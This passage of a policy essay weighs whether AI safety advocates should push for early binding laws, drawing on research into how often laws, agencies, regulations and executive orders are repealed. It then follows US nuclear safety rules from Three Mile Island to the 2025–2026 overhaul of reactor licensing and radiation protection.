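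The other danger is that governments will act only after serious harm. Leicht conceded in 2024 that his argument is less persuasive if AI can become very dangerous without smaller accidents first. Two months later he contrasted AI with nuclear power. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island sharply reduced support for nuclear power, but AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". Because the first major AI accident might be a catastrophe, he did not find waiting for a wake-up call a compelling strategy. This is a large concession, since keeping proposals ready helps only if an opening comes in time.

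The two sides disagree less about the content of a first law than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and his co-authors want rules that produce evidence, and Leicht supports reporting duties and outside testing, so they could probably agree on a modest transparency law. It is harder to decide whether to fight for much more when the chance of winning is low and a defeat would strengthen opponents of the rules.

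California offers a partial test. Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, which counts against Leicht's forecast that the opposition would be more effective the second time. But SB 53 was much milder than the vetoed bill, as Leicht's strategy recommends. The earlier fight may even have helped by making SB 53 look moderate. One state's experience is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Leicht also observed that many critics of the vetoed bill kept up their strong opposition even after its supporters had made substantive concessions. This complicates his own side's case, because if opponents respond so little to concessions, a modest bill may not reduce opposition much.

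### What changed in the autumn of 2026

In early 2025 Leicht's most discouraging claim was that safety advocates had almost no political leverage. Voters told pollsters that they favoured regulation but cared more about other issues, neither party had adopted the cause, and the proposals were too costly for a quiet bipartisan deal. Important parts of this diagnosis are now out of date. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, received no new donations in the quarter before the midterm elections. Funds that support safety rules had meanwhile become a major source of campaign money. By late September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as the outlier.

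Leicht's advice had started to shift before then. In January 2026 he predicted a short window for federal law after the midterms, which would close as presidential primary campaigns began in late 2027. He urged people who wanted a law to prepare for it and get something passed. In September, after leaders of several AI companies had called for slower development, he went further in an interview, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). He said the government would need to write any agreement among the companies into law so that none could defect, though he thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

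In 2024 Leicht advised against an early push for binding rules, so this is a real change of emphasis, though not a full reversal. He was explaining what a slowdown would require, and as recently as March he called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in *Threading the Needle* (Leicht, 2026).

Advocates who want to act quickly are split over whether to keep pursuing legislation. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, argues that the release of the model Fable 5 opened a brief window of attention that advocates should use now. Others have given up on legislation because they expect AI to automate its own development before any legislature can respond. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), replies that if law really were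 too slow, advocates could only try to persuade AI companies to restrain themselves, which she calls "a terrible plan". Hashim considers the states, led by California, the best hope for fast action.

A federal law remains difficult to pass. In mid-September, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged agreement on one almost unimaginable in 2026. Leicht had expected the president to sign a bill if Congress could agree on one. Londono (2026) is less sure. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute after the midterms, he observed that many members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation but would have to get it past a possible veto. He saw this as a chance for a light-touch law. People who oppose strict rules may now want a small federal law too, which matters to anyone who fears that a weak first law will block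 a stronger one.

### Three questions behind the dispute

Most of this disagreement depends on facts that neither side has established, such as how often governments undo rules they have enacted. If they seldom do, a law is worth a large political sacrifice, but a weak law is also more dangerous because it will probably last. If they often do, a law passed early may not survive the next election.

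It is unclear whether accusing a rule of creating barriers to entry makes its reversal more likely. Leicht noticed that opponents called testing requirements regulatory capture when leading developers favoured them. This accusation might turn legislators against a rule, or opponents might make it about rules they would have fought anyway. In the second case, exempting small companies could make a rule fairer without making it less likely to be repealed.

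If the design of a rule can prevent its reversal, supporters may be able to pass a strong law early and still protect it. If it can't, the rule's survival depends mostly on who wins office, and supporters would do better to focus on elections than on drafting.

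## How often laws, regulations and executive orders are undone

Famous repeals are a poor guide to how common repeal is, because people remember them and forget the rules that nobody touched. A better starting point is the base rate, which is how often rules of a given kind are undone. No single base rate covers all rules. Researchers have counted laws, government programmes, agencies, regulations and executive orders separately, and they disagree about what counts as an ending.

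### Laws

Some of the best evidence on how long policies last comes from American state referendums. According to IRISS, Stanford's social science research institute, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced what happened to more than 800 policies that voters narrowly passed or rejected after 1900. All of them came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually half the vote.

The study uses close votes because popularity could otherwise explain why a policy lasts. A policy that wins 70 per cent of the vote might outlast one that wins 30 per cent because more people like it, not because it passed. A regression discontinuity design avoids this problem by comparing cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. A measure that won 50.5 per cent and one that won 49.5 per cent probably had much the same support, and something as trivial as the weather on polling day may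 have separated them. If the narrow winners and narrow losers look very different decades later, the result of the vote is the most likely cause.

Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed.

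The 80 per cent is a survival rate, while the 40 points measure how much difference passage made. The second figure is smaller because supporters of a defeated policy often tried again and won, mostly within the first few decades. Estimates of a law's effects over a century should therefore be discounted for the chance that a similar law would have passed later anyway.

Freitas-Groff argues that the results of policy votes last because attention fades. Once a vote is over, campaigners and politicians turn to other things, and the result stands even if the public would now choose differently. He found no evidence that policies built their own support over time, contrary to what the theory of policy feedback predicts. For people who want to legislate early, this suggests that a law may last whether or not it gains support.

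Referendums are an unusual way to make policy, and legislators may hesitate to overturn a popular vote. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums, although proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. He had too few policies on any one topic to say much about, for example, pollution rules. He also counted a policy as in force if some version of it was, so a weakened law could still count as having survived.

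Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, catalogued every major repeal of a federal law from 1877 to 2012. They found 89, including the repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and of several New Deal statutes in the 1990s. That is about 1.3 per two-year Congress, so a typical Congress repeals very few major laws. Calculating a repeal rate would also require the number of major laws in force, which the count does not include.

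Ragusa and Birkhead later wrote a book on the subject, which Ragusa summarises in *Undoing Past Policies*. They sorted 60 years of bills into five types, including new laws, amendments and repeals, and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber or become law. Ragusa thinks this is partly because there is little to bargain over. The sponsor of a new law can add or move provisions to win votes, but a repeal offers a choice between the current policy and the old one. People who benefit from the law will also resist losing it. The party that passed it will usually defend it, even if it works badly, to protect the party's reputation and deny its rival a victory.

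Congress was much more likely to repeal laws when the majority party had just won control after a long time in the minority, and when its members seldom voted against one another. Control of both Congress and the White House was only a weak predictor by itself. The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 met both conditions, and by the end of the decade they had repealed the national speed limit, the main federal cash welfare programme, and the Glass-Steagall restrictions on banks. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective.

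Laws are most likely to be repealed in their first ten years, after which the probability drops sharply. But a transcript from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes the book as finding that the probability rises at first after the president signs a law. That makes sense if opponents need an election or two to gain the power to act.

Ragusa used these findings to predict that the Congress elected in 2024 would struggle to repeal two of Biden's main laws, the Inflation Reduction Act and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories. Republicans were not newly ascendant, and many represented districts that received the subsidies. Eighteen House Republicans had asked the Speaker not to repeal the energy tax credits prematurely. In July 2025 Congress ended many of those credits early but left other parts of the Inflation Reduction Act in place. The prediction about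 outright repeal was correct, but a count of repeals would not include the clean energy industry's loss of these credits.

### Programmes and agencies

A law can stay in force after the programmes it created have ended. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and found far more cuts, changes and terminations than scholars had expected. They estimated hazard rates, which measure the chance that something that exists at the start of a period will end during it.

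According to the Niskanen Center transcript, the chance that Congress would change or end a programme was 4 to 5 per cent a year during its first ten years, and the chance that Congress would end it was about 1 per cent a year. About 15 per cent of programmes ended within 20 years. Those that lasted about a decade were much more likely to continue unaltered.

Programmes changed more often when control of Congress switched parties. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* also notes a sharp rise in the number of programmes ended in the first year of the Reagan administration.

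Agencies' reputation for permanence comes partly from a flawed sample. In a 1976 study, Herbert Kaufman counted only 27 terminations among 421 agencies. But he looked at the agencies that existed in 1923 and in 1973, so he missed any that the government created and abolished in between. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be more fragile.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the end of that period. Lewis gives the share as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years in the data, so the average chance of an agency ending in a given year was about 3.8 per cent (251 divided by 6,550), several times the rate for programmes.

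This figure makes government look less stable than it is. Lewis's sample includes agencies that Congress meant to be temporary, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation. He also counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even when some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board.

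Lewis identifies political turnover as one of the main reasons agencies are terminated. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had annoyed members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices and angered Southern conservatives with a survey in Mississippi that touched on race. When the Eisenhower administration took office, its agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and divided its functions between two other agencies. Lewis suggests that if opponents can end agencies this easily, designing an agency to protect it from them may achieve little.

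British evidence on whether political turnover endangers agencies is mixed. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to abolish those that earlier ministers had created. How well an agency met its targets did not affect its risk of abolition. O'Leary (2015) examined the coalition government's large-scale closure of public bodies in 2010 and found that an agency's type and age affected its chances of survival, but political turnover did not. A single round of closures during a budget crisis may be a special case, since a government looking for savings has reasons to close its allies' agencies too.

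### Turning survival into a yearly risk

Survival figures are easier to compare as yearly rates. Suppose that the hazard is the same every year. If *h* is that hazard and *S* is the share still in existence after *t* years, then

*S* = (1 − *h*)^*t*, which gives *h* = 1 − *S*^(1/*t*).

If 15 out of 100 programmes die within 20 years, *S* is 0.85 and the hazard is about 0.8 per cent a year.

Suppose ten of those 15 programmes ended in the first four years because their opponents had taken office. The hazard in that period would be 2.6 per cent a year, more than three times the average. The other five ended over the following 16 years, at a rate of less than 0.4 per cent a year. An analyst using the average would have expected only three programmes to end in the first four years.

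The same average underestimates how many programmes survive in the long run. At a constant 0.8 per cent a year, only 44 of the 100 programmes would last a century. If the hazard stayed at its later, lower level after year 20, about 64 would.

The real programmes were less lopsided than this. A hazard of 1 per cent a year removes nearly ten programmes in 100 over the first decade, which leaves about five to end in the second. But these averages combine programmes that met a hostile Congress early with others that never did. Supporters of a new safety rule need to know the hazard when opponents hold power, which is probably well above the average.

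### Regulations

Nobody has a survival rate for all federal regulations, but reversals under the Congressional Review Act are easy to count. Congress used the Act only once before 2017, to cancel a Clinton-era rule on workplace ergonomics in 2001. According to Balla, Dooling and Pérez, it then cancelled 16 rules early in Trump's first term. It cancelled three in 2021, after Biden took office, and 22 in 2025, including a tax reporting rule for crypto brokers. Ballotpedia's total as of December 2025 was also 42.

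Congress has used this procedure to cancel 42 regulations in almost three decades, a tiny share of the thousands that agencies issue each year. All 42 cancellations followed a change of party in the White House. If an agency submits a rule fewer than 60 working days before a Congress adjourns, the next Congress gets a new 60-day period in which to cancel it. A regulation completed in an outgoing president's last months therefore faces a much higher risk for a brief period, after which Congress can no longer use the procedure against it.

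The count also leaves out rules that agencies abandoned under threat. Members of Congress introduced 211 resolutions of disapproval between 1996 and 2020. In 1998, the government suspended a rule on home health care agencies without any vote, soon after two resolutions targeted it. Agencies also sometimes reissue cancelled rules. The Labor Department reissued one on drug testing in 2019, and the Securities and Exchange Commission reissued one on payments by oil and mining companies in 2021. Both agencies argued that the new versions differed enough from the old ones to be legal.

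Agencies that repeal their own rules risk losing in court, as they did in most of the legal challenges to deregulation in Trump's first term. The best-known defeat concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), an Obama administration policy that protected from deportation many immigrants who had arrived as children. DACA was not a formal regulation, but in 2020 the Supreme Court still blocked the Trump administration's attempt to end it. The Court held that the government had failed to consider that people in the programme had started degrees, bought homes and had children in reliance on it.

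The ruling still allowed the department to end DACA. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the department could decide that other concerns outweighed people's reliance on the program, as long as it considered that reliance. A government that loses a case like this can try again with better reasons if it has enough time left in office, so courts protect a rule more from a hasty repeal than from a careful one.

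### Executive orders

Most executive orders last, even though a president can revoke an earlier order with a signature. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, found that political disagreement between presidents shortens the life of an order. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended Thrower's data to cover nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021, and found that presidents had never revoked 74 per cent of the non-ceremonial ones.

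An average executive order had an 11 per cent chance of being revoked during the next presidential term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. It was also about 3 points higher if the order dated from a period when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, perhaps because the president had less need to compromise.

Many revocations have little to do with politics. Most revoked orders were revoked by a president of the same party as the one who signed them, and in 29 per cent of cases by the same president. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. These make up about 23 per cent of the revocations in Thrower's original data, and excluding them weakens the main results.

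Counting revocations alone also misses partial changes. The manuscript *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 per cent, amended 21 per cent and superseded 9 per cent, with some orders falling into more than one group. New presidents tend to revoke a limited number of their predecessors' orders. In their first years, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's.

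Some orders last because revoking them would achieve little. Presidents revoked 21 per cent of the orders that released, moved or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. A new president cannot easily take back land the government has sold or secrets it has published. Orders that mainly give agencies new tasks, such as Biden's 2023 order on AI, don't have this protection. Lowande and Poznansky estimate that most orders were hard to undo before the early 1950s, but only about one in five has been since the Reagan administration.

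### Weak supporters and fragile orders

Laws seem to be more durable than executive orders when a hostile government takes over. One reason is that laws are legally harder to undo. Foster proposes another in *Persistent unilateral action*. A group with a lot of political power can get what it wants from Congress and later use the same power to defend the law. A weak group has to settle for unilateral action by a president, and it is often still weak when an opponent takes office. Orders would then be undone more often than laws even if both were equally easy to undo.

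Foster argues that comparing laws with executive orders mixes two causes, and so exaggerates how much writing a policy into statute protects it. He does not deny that legal barriers matter.

Foster cites as an example of a fragile policy the Mexico City policy, which withholds American aid from foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. Reagan introduced it, Clinton cancelled it, and every later change of party in the White House has reversed it. Foster argues that the reversals continue because neither side gains enough strength from a few years of its preferred policy to keep it in place.

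Federal policy on cannabis went differently. In 2009 Obama's Justice Department issued a memo telling prosecutors not to prioritise cases against people who used or sold medical cannabis in compliance with state law. When Colorado and Washington legalised recreational use in 2012, many people expected the federal government to intervene, but the department issued a second memo that largely left the matter to the states. A legal industry grew, employing people, paying taxes and spending increasing amounts on lobbying.

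Trump's first attorney general, Jeff Sessions, opposed legalisation and rescinded the memos in January 2018. Senator Cory Gardner of Colorado, a Republican who had not supported legalisation in 2012, responded by blocking 20 nominations to the Justice Department. He stopped after about three months, when he received a promise that the department would leave Colorado's industry alone. The policy's effect outlasted the memos, with no clear sign by January 2020 that the department had resumed enforcement.

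Foster uses a mathematical model to work out what would follow if feedback could strengthen a group, but does not measure how often it does. Freitas-Groff did not find such feedback, which suggests that it may not be common. Cannabis was also a favourable case for feedback, because the policy created businesses that depended on it.

### Why survival on paper overstates real survival

Most of these studies record whether a rule still exists, which is easier to check than whether anyone applies it. The Affordable Care Act, for example, still requires people to have health insurance, but in 2017 Congress cut the penalty for not having it to zero. A count of surviving laws would include the act, and even a count of surviving provisions might include the requirement.

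Agencies can also lose their capacity to act while still legally existing. In 2025 officials from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, put almost all the staff of the community service agency AmeriCorps on leave and ordered almost half its grants terminated. Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure* describes this as an attempt to effectively eliminate the agency. Congress had passed no law to abolish it. If the government did the same to a safety regulator, its rules would remain in force, but it would have few staff to carry out inspections.

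Counting formal endings can also overstate how much policy was undone. The cannabis memos lost their legal force but kept their effect, and many of the agencies in Lewis's data ended while their work continued. For safety rules, though, survival on paper probably overstates durability more often than formal endings understate it, because these rules usually depend on officials to enforce them.

### Publicity makes reversal more likely

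If policies last because people stop paying attention to them, those that stay in the news should be less durable. Freitas-Groff found this pattern in referendums, which were less persistent if they had received more press coverage before the campaign or directly affected more people. The effect was not large, and the size of a policy's impact made no clear difference. James and colleagues similarly found that British ministers were especially likely to close their predecessors' agencies when those agencies received a lot of media attention.

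However, even very famous laws often survive attempts to repeal them. In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) used newspaper coverage and party platforms to identify the three largest drives to repeal a domestic policy since 1900. The drives targeted Prohibition, the Affordable Care Act, and a clause of the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 that lets states ban contracts requiring workers to pay union fees. Only Prohibition was repealed, in 1933, 14 years after the states ratified it. Democrats called for the repeal of all or part of Taft-Hartley in nine party platforms between 1948 and 1980, but the clause is still law.

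Three cases cannot establish how often laws are undone, and Mayhew and Yan chose these because the fights were so large. The cases do show that a party can campaign against a law for decades, win elections and still not get rid of it.

The survival rates of ordinary policies probably overstate how likely an AI safety law is to last. Such a law is still in its first decade, when the risk of repeal is highest, and it concerns a technology that is constantly in the news. The referendums lasted largely because people lost interest in them, and few people expect the public to lose interest in AI soon.

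## Nuclear power: rules tightened, loosened and kept

Nuclear power has usually been in the news, so public indifference has done little to protect its safety rules. American regulators tightened them after an accident in 1979 and are now loosening many of them. Germany, Sweden and Belgium went beyond strict rules and decided to close all their reactors. Germany did so, but Sweden and Belgium abandoned their plans.

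### From the Atomic Energy Commission to Three Mile Island

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and keeping it safe. By the early 1970s, critics were accusing the AEC of serving the industry it was meant to regulate. In hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a young campaign group, revealed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted the systems would work as planned.

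Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection, and a separate body, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. One reason for the split was the charge that industry had captured the AEC. Another was that Presidents Nixon and Ford wanted an agency that could develop new sources of energy after the oil embargo of 1973. The split mainly changed who enforced the rules. The NRC inherited the AEC's regulations, including the 1956 reactor licensing rules, known as Part 50, which it still uses.

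In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required better control rooms, more training for operators and emergency plans for the surrounding area.

The power companies also set up their own inspection body by the end of that year, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams visit each plant and grade it. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but insurers consider them when setting premiums. The companies had a strong reason to police one another, since a second accident at any plant could have closed them all. INPO has survived every change of government since, which is easier for a private body because no president can abolish it.

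Utilities had begun to cancel reactor orders before the accident, in the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and building costs rose. The accident and the new rules worsened the industry's decline but did not start it. The NRC did not authorise another new reactor until 2012.

### The complaint that the rules suit only old designs

Nearly all American power reactors are large and cooled by ordinary water. Newer companies want to build smaller reactors, some cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. Many of the NRC's detailed requirements assume water cooling, so these companies have had to work out which rules apply and ask for exemptions from the rest.

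Investors in new reactor designs argue that the licensing rules are a barrier to entry. Nucleation Capital's *U.S. Federal Nuclear Legislation Since 2019* describes a licensing system "written only for giant 1970s light-water plants". On this account, the incumbents are the manufacturers and owners of those plants. Utility Dive notes that conventional developers have favoured the NRC's newer licensing path, Part 52, since the late 1980s. In December 2024 the start-up Last Energy joined Texas and Utah in suing the NRC, arguing that very small reactors should not need its licences.

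This accusation is milder than the one David Sacks made against Anthropic. The investors say that regulators wrote rules for the only reactors they knew, which helped the companies that built those reactors. They do not allege that Westinghouse or General Electric lobbied for the rules to keep out molten salt reactors. If the investors are right, the natural remedy is a second set of rules for new designs. Congress ordered one in 2019, and the NRC published it in March 2026 as Part 53. A draft NRC analysis, quoted in ANS's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, estimated that the new path would save the industry and the agency $53.6 million to $68.2 million for a single applicant. Savings of that size would matter far more to a start-up than to a large utility.

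Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 by 393 votes to 13 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate, and President Biden signed it that July. The act lowered fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors, and Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that it relaxed the old ban on majority foreign ownership of nuclear plants. Congress also told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include efficient licensing as well as safety. Congress had taken the job of promoting nuclear power away from the regulator in the 1970s, and it partly reversed that change by asking the regulator not to obstruct the industry unnecessarily.

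A newcomer with an unusual design could get a permit fairly quickly even before most of the new rules existed. TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, applied under the old Part 50 for a permit to build a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The NRC had scheduled 27 months for the review and took 18, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which campaigns for advanced reactors. The Alliance credits better project management and communication for recent improvements. TerraPower is unusually rich, however, so its success is weaker evidence about companies that struggle to pay for the application.

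### What the order of May 2025 had produced by its deadline

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives a deadline of nine months for proposed rules and 18 months, or 23 November 2026, for final rules.

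In March 2026 NRC officials said they would meet the deadline in Executive Order 14300, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last revised on 1 September, lists 28 rules under the order, 15 of them with expected completion dates after the deadline. Two weeks later the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, that the work would continue "well into next year".

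The rules the NRC finished on time mostly concern procedure. The expected dates in this table come from the September timeline.

| Subject of the rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expiry dates for existing regulations | Final in January 2026, with part withdrawn |
| Mandatory hearings, made more flexible | Final in April 2026 |
| Use of test data from Energy and War Department reactors | Final in October 2026 |
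| Faster hearings when someone contests a licence | Final in October 2026 |
| Narrower role for the NRC's safety advisers | Issued in November 2026, open to objections |
| Microreactor licensing | Proposed; expected January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | Proposed; expected February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed; expected February 2027 |
| General overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight | Proposed; expected February 2027 |

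The test-data rule was the first major change to the reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that a company can now rely on results from a government demonstration reactor, but it must identify any differences in design, site or hazards and still meet every NRC requirement. The hearings rule is meant to settle most disputes in about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). It starts hearings while NRC staff are still reviewing the application and does not change the safety standards for a licence.

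The change to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel that advises the NRC on reactor hazards, affects the substance of regulation more directly. Under the new rule, the panel will concentrate on first-of-a-kind designs and emerging safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC issued the change as a "direct final rule", which skips the proposal stage, but an agency normally withdraws such a rule if it receives serious objections. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, gives 17 December as the last day for comments.

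By contrast, the general overhaul of reactor licensing is still a proposal. It is 553 pages long, and Patel (2026) describes it in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* as possibly the most consequential in a generation. The NRC still has to work through the public comments, and rushing to meet the order's deadline would have risked a defeat in court.

### Rules that expire unless someone renews them

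One of the completed rules could make later repeals easier. In April 2025 another executive order, on energy regulation, directed the NRC and several other agencies to put conditional sunset dates into their regulations. Each such regulation lapses on its sunset date unless the agency reviews and extends it. The order called for a first date one year after each agency's sunset rule took effect and allowed extensions of up to five years at a time.

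The NRC completed its Sunset Rule in January 2026 and listed 39 parts of its regulations as affected. It withdrew part of the rule, and in April it dealt separately with the requirement to assess the effects of a large aircraft hitting a new reactor.

When a regulation has an expiry date, officials who want to keep it have to act, whereas normally those who want to repeal it do. It can lapse because officials were busy or short of staff. Supporters of expiry dates would reply that regular reviews remove requirements nobody needs. The harm depends largely on which regulations have expiry dates, since losing an obsolete reporting form would do none.

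Congress has meanwhile made some of the loosening harder to undo. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a broad law on infrastructure permits (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). It contains four nuclear bills, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Summary of the Nuclear Bills*. In the version a House committee considered in June, one of them ended the duty to hold a hearing on uncontested reactor applications (Hill Heat, 2026). A later president could revoke Executive Order 14300 in a day, but would need Congress to restore that duty.

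The same law includes a bill to make the Energy Department's nuclear safety standards and approvals more transparent, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*. That should please supporters of oversight.

### Radiation: the model, the limits and the duty to go lower

The most disputed proposal, published on 15 July 2026, concerns how much radiation people may receive. American rules have rested on a scientific model, a set of dose limits, and a duty to keep doses below those limits where reasonable.

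Under the linear no-threshold model, any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer, and the extra risk is proportional to the dose. If *D* is the dose, *k* a constant and *R* the extra risk, then

*R* = *k* × *D*.

The usual American unit of radiation dose is the rem, which is 1,000 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem. The NRC's estimates imply that *k* is about 0.05 per cent per rem for fatal cancer. A worker who receives 5 rem in a year, the legal limit, would add about 0.25 percentage points to the lifetime risk of dying from cancer. The limit for a member of the public is 100 millirem a year.

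If the model is right, someone just below the limit still runs some risk, and part of it may be cheap to avoid. American rules have addressed this since 1971 with a duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Suppose a repair will give a worker 1 rem, and a shield would halve that. The dose limit does not require the shield. One way to judge whether it is reasonable is to use the NRC's example value of $5,200 for each rem that one person avoids. Avoiding half a rem is then worth $2,600, so the shield is worth buying at $2,000 but not at $4,000.

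Critics say that regulators and companies stopped making this calculation and instead pushed doses as low as they could. Executive Order 14300 went further and criticized the model itself. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, quotes the order's claim that the model and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" and make plants guard against radiation below natural levels. The order directed the NRC to reconsider both and to consider fixed limits instead.

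The NRC kept the model because it found that no alternative had enough scientific support to use in regulation. Published results from large studies of radiation workers support that finding so far, as they show some cancer risks rising in a straight line even at low doses. *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) argues that keeping the model makes the proposal more likely to survive in court, because the NRC reached the same conclusion in 2021 and little new evidence has appeared since.

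It proposed to replace ALARA with a "graded approach" that sets specific duties at specific doses. Employers would still have to train workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who may receive more than 0.5 rem. They could use a cost-benefit calculation to show that a further measure is not worthwhile, but would no longer have a general duty to keep doses as low as is reasonable.

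The ordinary dose limits would stay, as the NRC (2026) stressed in its announcement, but several related provisions would loosen. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year, with less paperwork than the current exceptions process requires, as long as the five-year total stayed within 25 rem. Companies could apply for higher public limits case by case. The constraint on radioactive emissions would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year, and a plant could propose a higher constraint for itself, below 100 millirem, if it showed that reducing emissions would cost too much.

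### Do the changes make anyone less safe?

Nieh said that the NRC was "raising the standard for regulatory clarity, not lowering the standard for safety". Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at UCS, argued in its *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the changes would expose people to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money".

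Nieh's claim is about the limits, while Lyman's is mainly about exposures below them. Lyman's argument is stronger on emissions, where the NRC itself expects a higher limit to raise the permitted risk. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the agency calculated that the risk of a fatal cancer over 70 years would rise from 0.04 to 0.09 cases per 100 people. Among 10,000 people exposed at the full constraint for all 70 years, that would mean nine deaths instead of four. Few people, if any, are exposed to that much, but it is hard to call the change just a clarification.

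The effect on workers depends on how employers use their new freedom. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told ABC News (*As Trump boosts nuclear power*, 2026) that companies would keep reducing doses. They have some reason to, since work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Two health physicists interviewed by Nuclear News took positions between the NRC and UCS. Amir Bahadori agreed that people had "consistently misinterpreted" ALARA but still approved of the principle. Nicole Martinez favoured the graded approach but worried that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses, and she did not see how the NRC could extend the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime exposure.

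The savings look small. The NRC expects the industry to save about $9.5 million a year, and state and federal regulators $1 million. At $5,200 per rem, an additional 2,000 rem or so a year, totaled across everyone exposed, would cancel the benefit. Under the linear model, that dose would cause about one more fatal cancer a year. The $5,200 is in 2014 dollars, so adjusting it for inflation would lower the break-even dose.

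These modest figures suggest that the NRC expects existing plants to change little, and Nieh has said the same. He thinks companies designing small reactors will gain the most, because they would know from the start what protection they need. That may be true, but the savings estimate offers little support for this claim about speed and certainty.

UCS also revived the charge that the NRC is a captured regulator. Chanese Forté, a UCS scientist, objected to rules that follow the wishes of the president and of companies that stand to profit. The NRC must now submit significant rules for White House review, and the radiation proposal spent 41 days there, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Nieh denies that the agency has lost any independence. The proposal gives some support to both Nieh and UCS, because the NRC refused to abandon the linear model under pressure but dropped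 a duty it had defended five years earlier.

In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to remove ALARA, saying the duty required only reasonable measures. It says it still holds that view, but now argues that inconsistent enforcement is reason enough to remove the term. Opponents may argue in court that better guidance would solve the problem. The NRC considered that option and concluded that it would fail.

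ALARA has so far stayed in force for more than 50 years, through eight changes of party in the White House.

### Laws to close reactors in Germany, Sweden and Belgium

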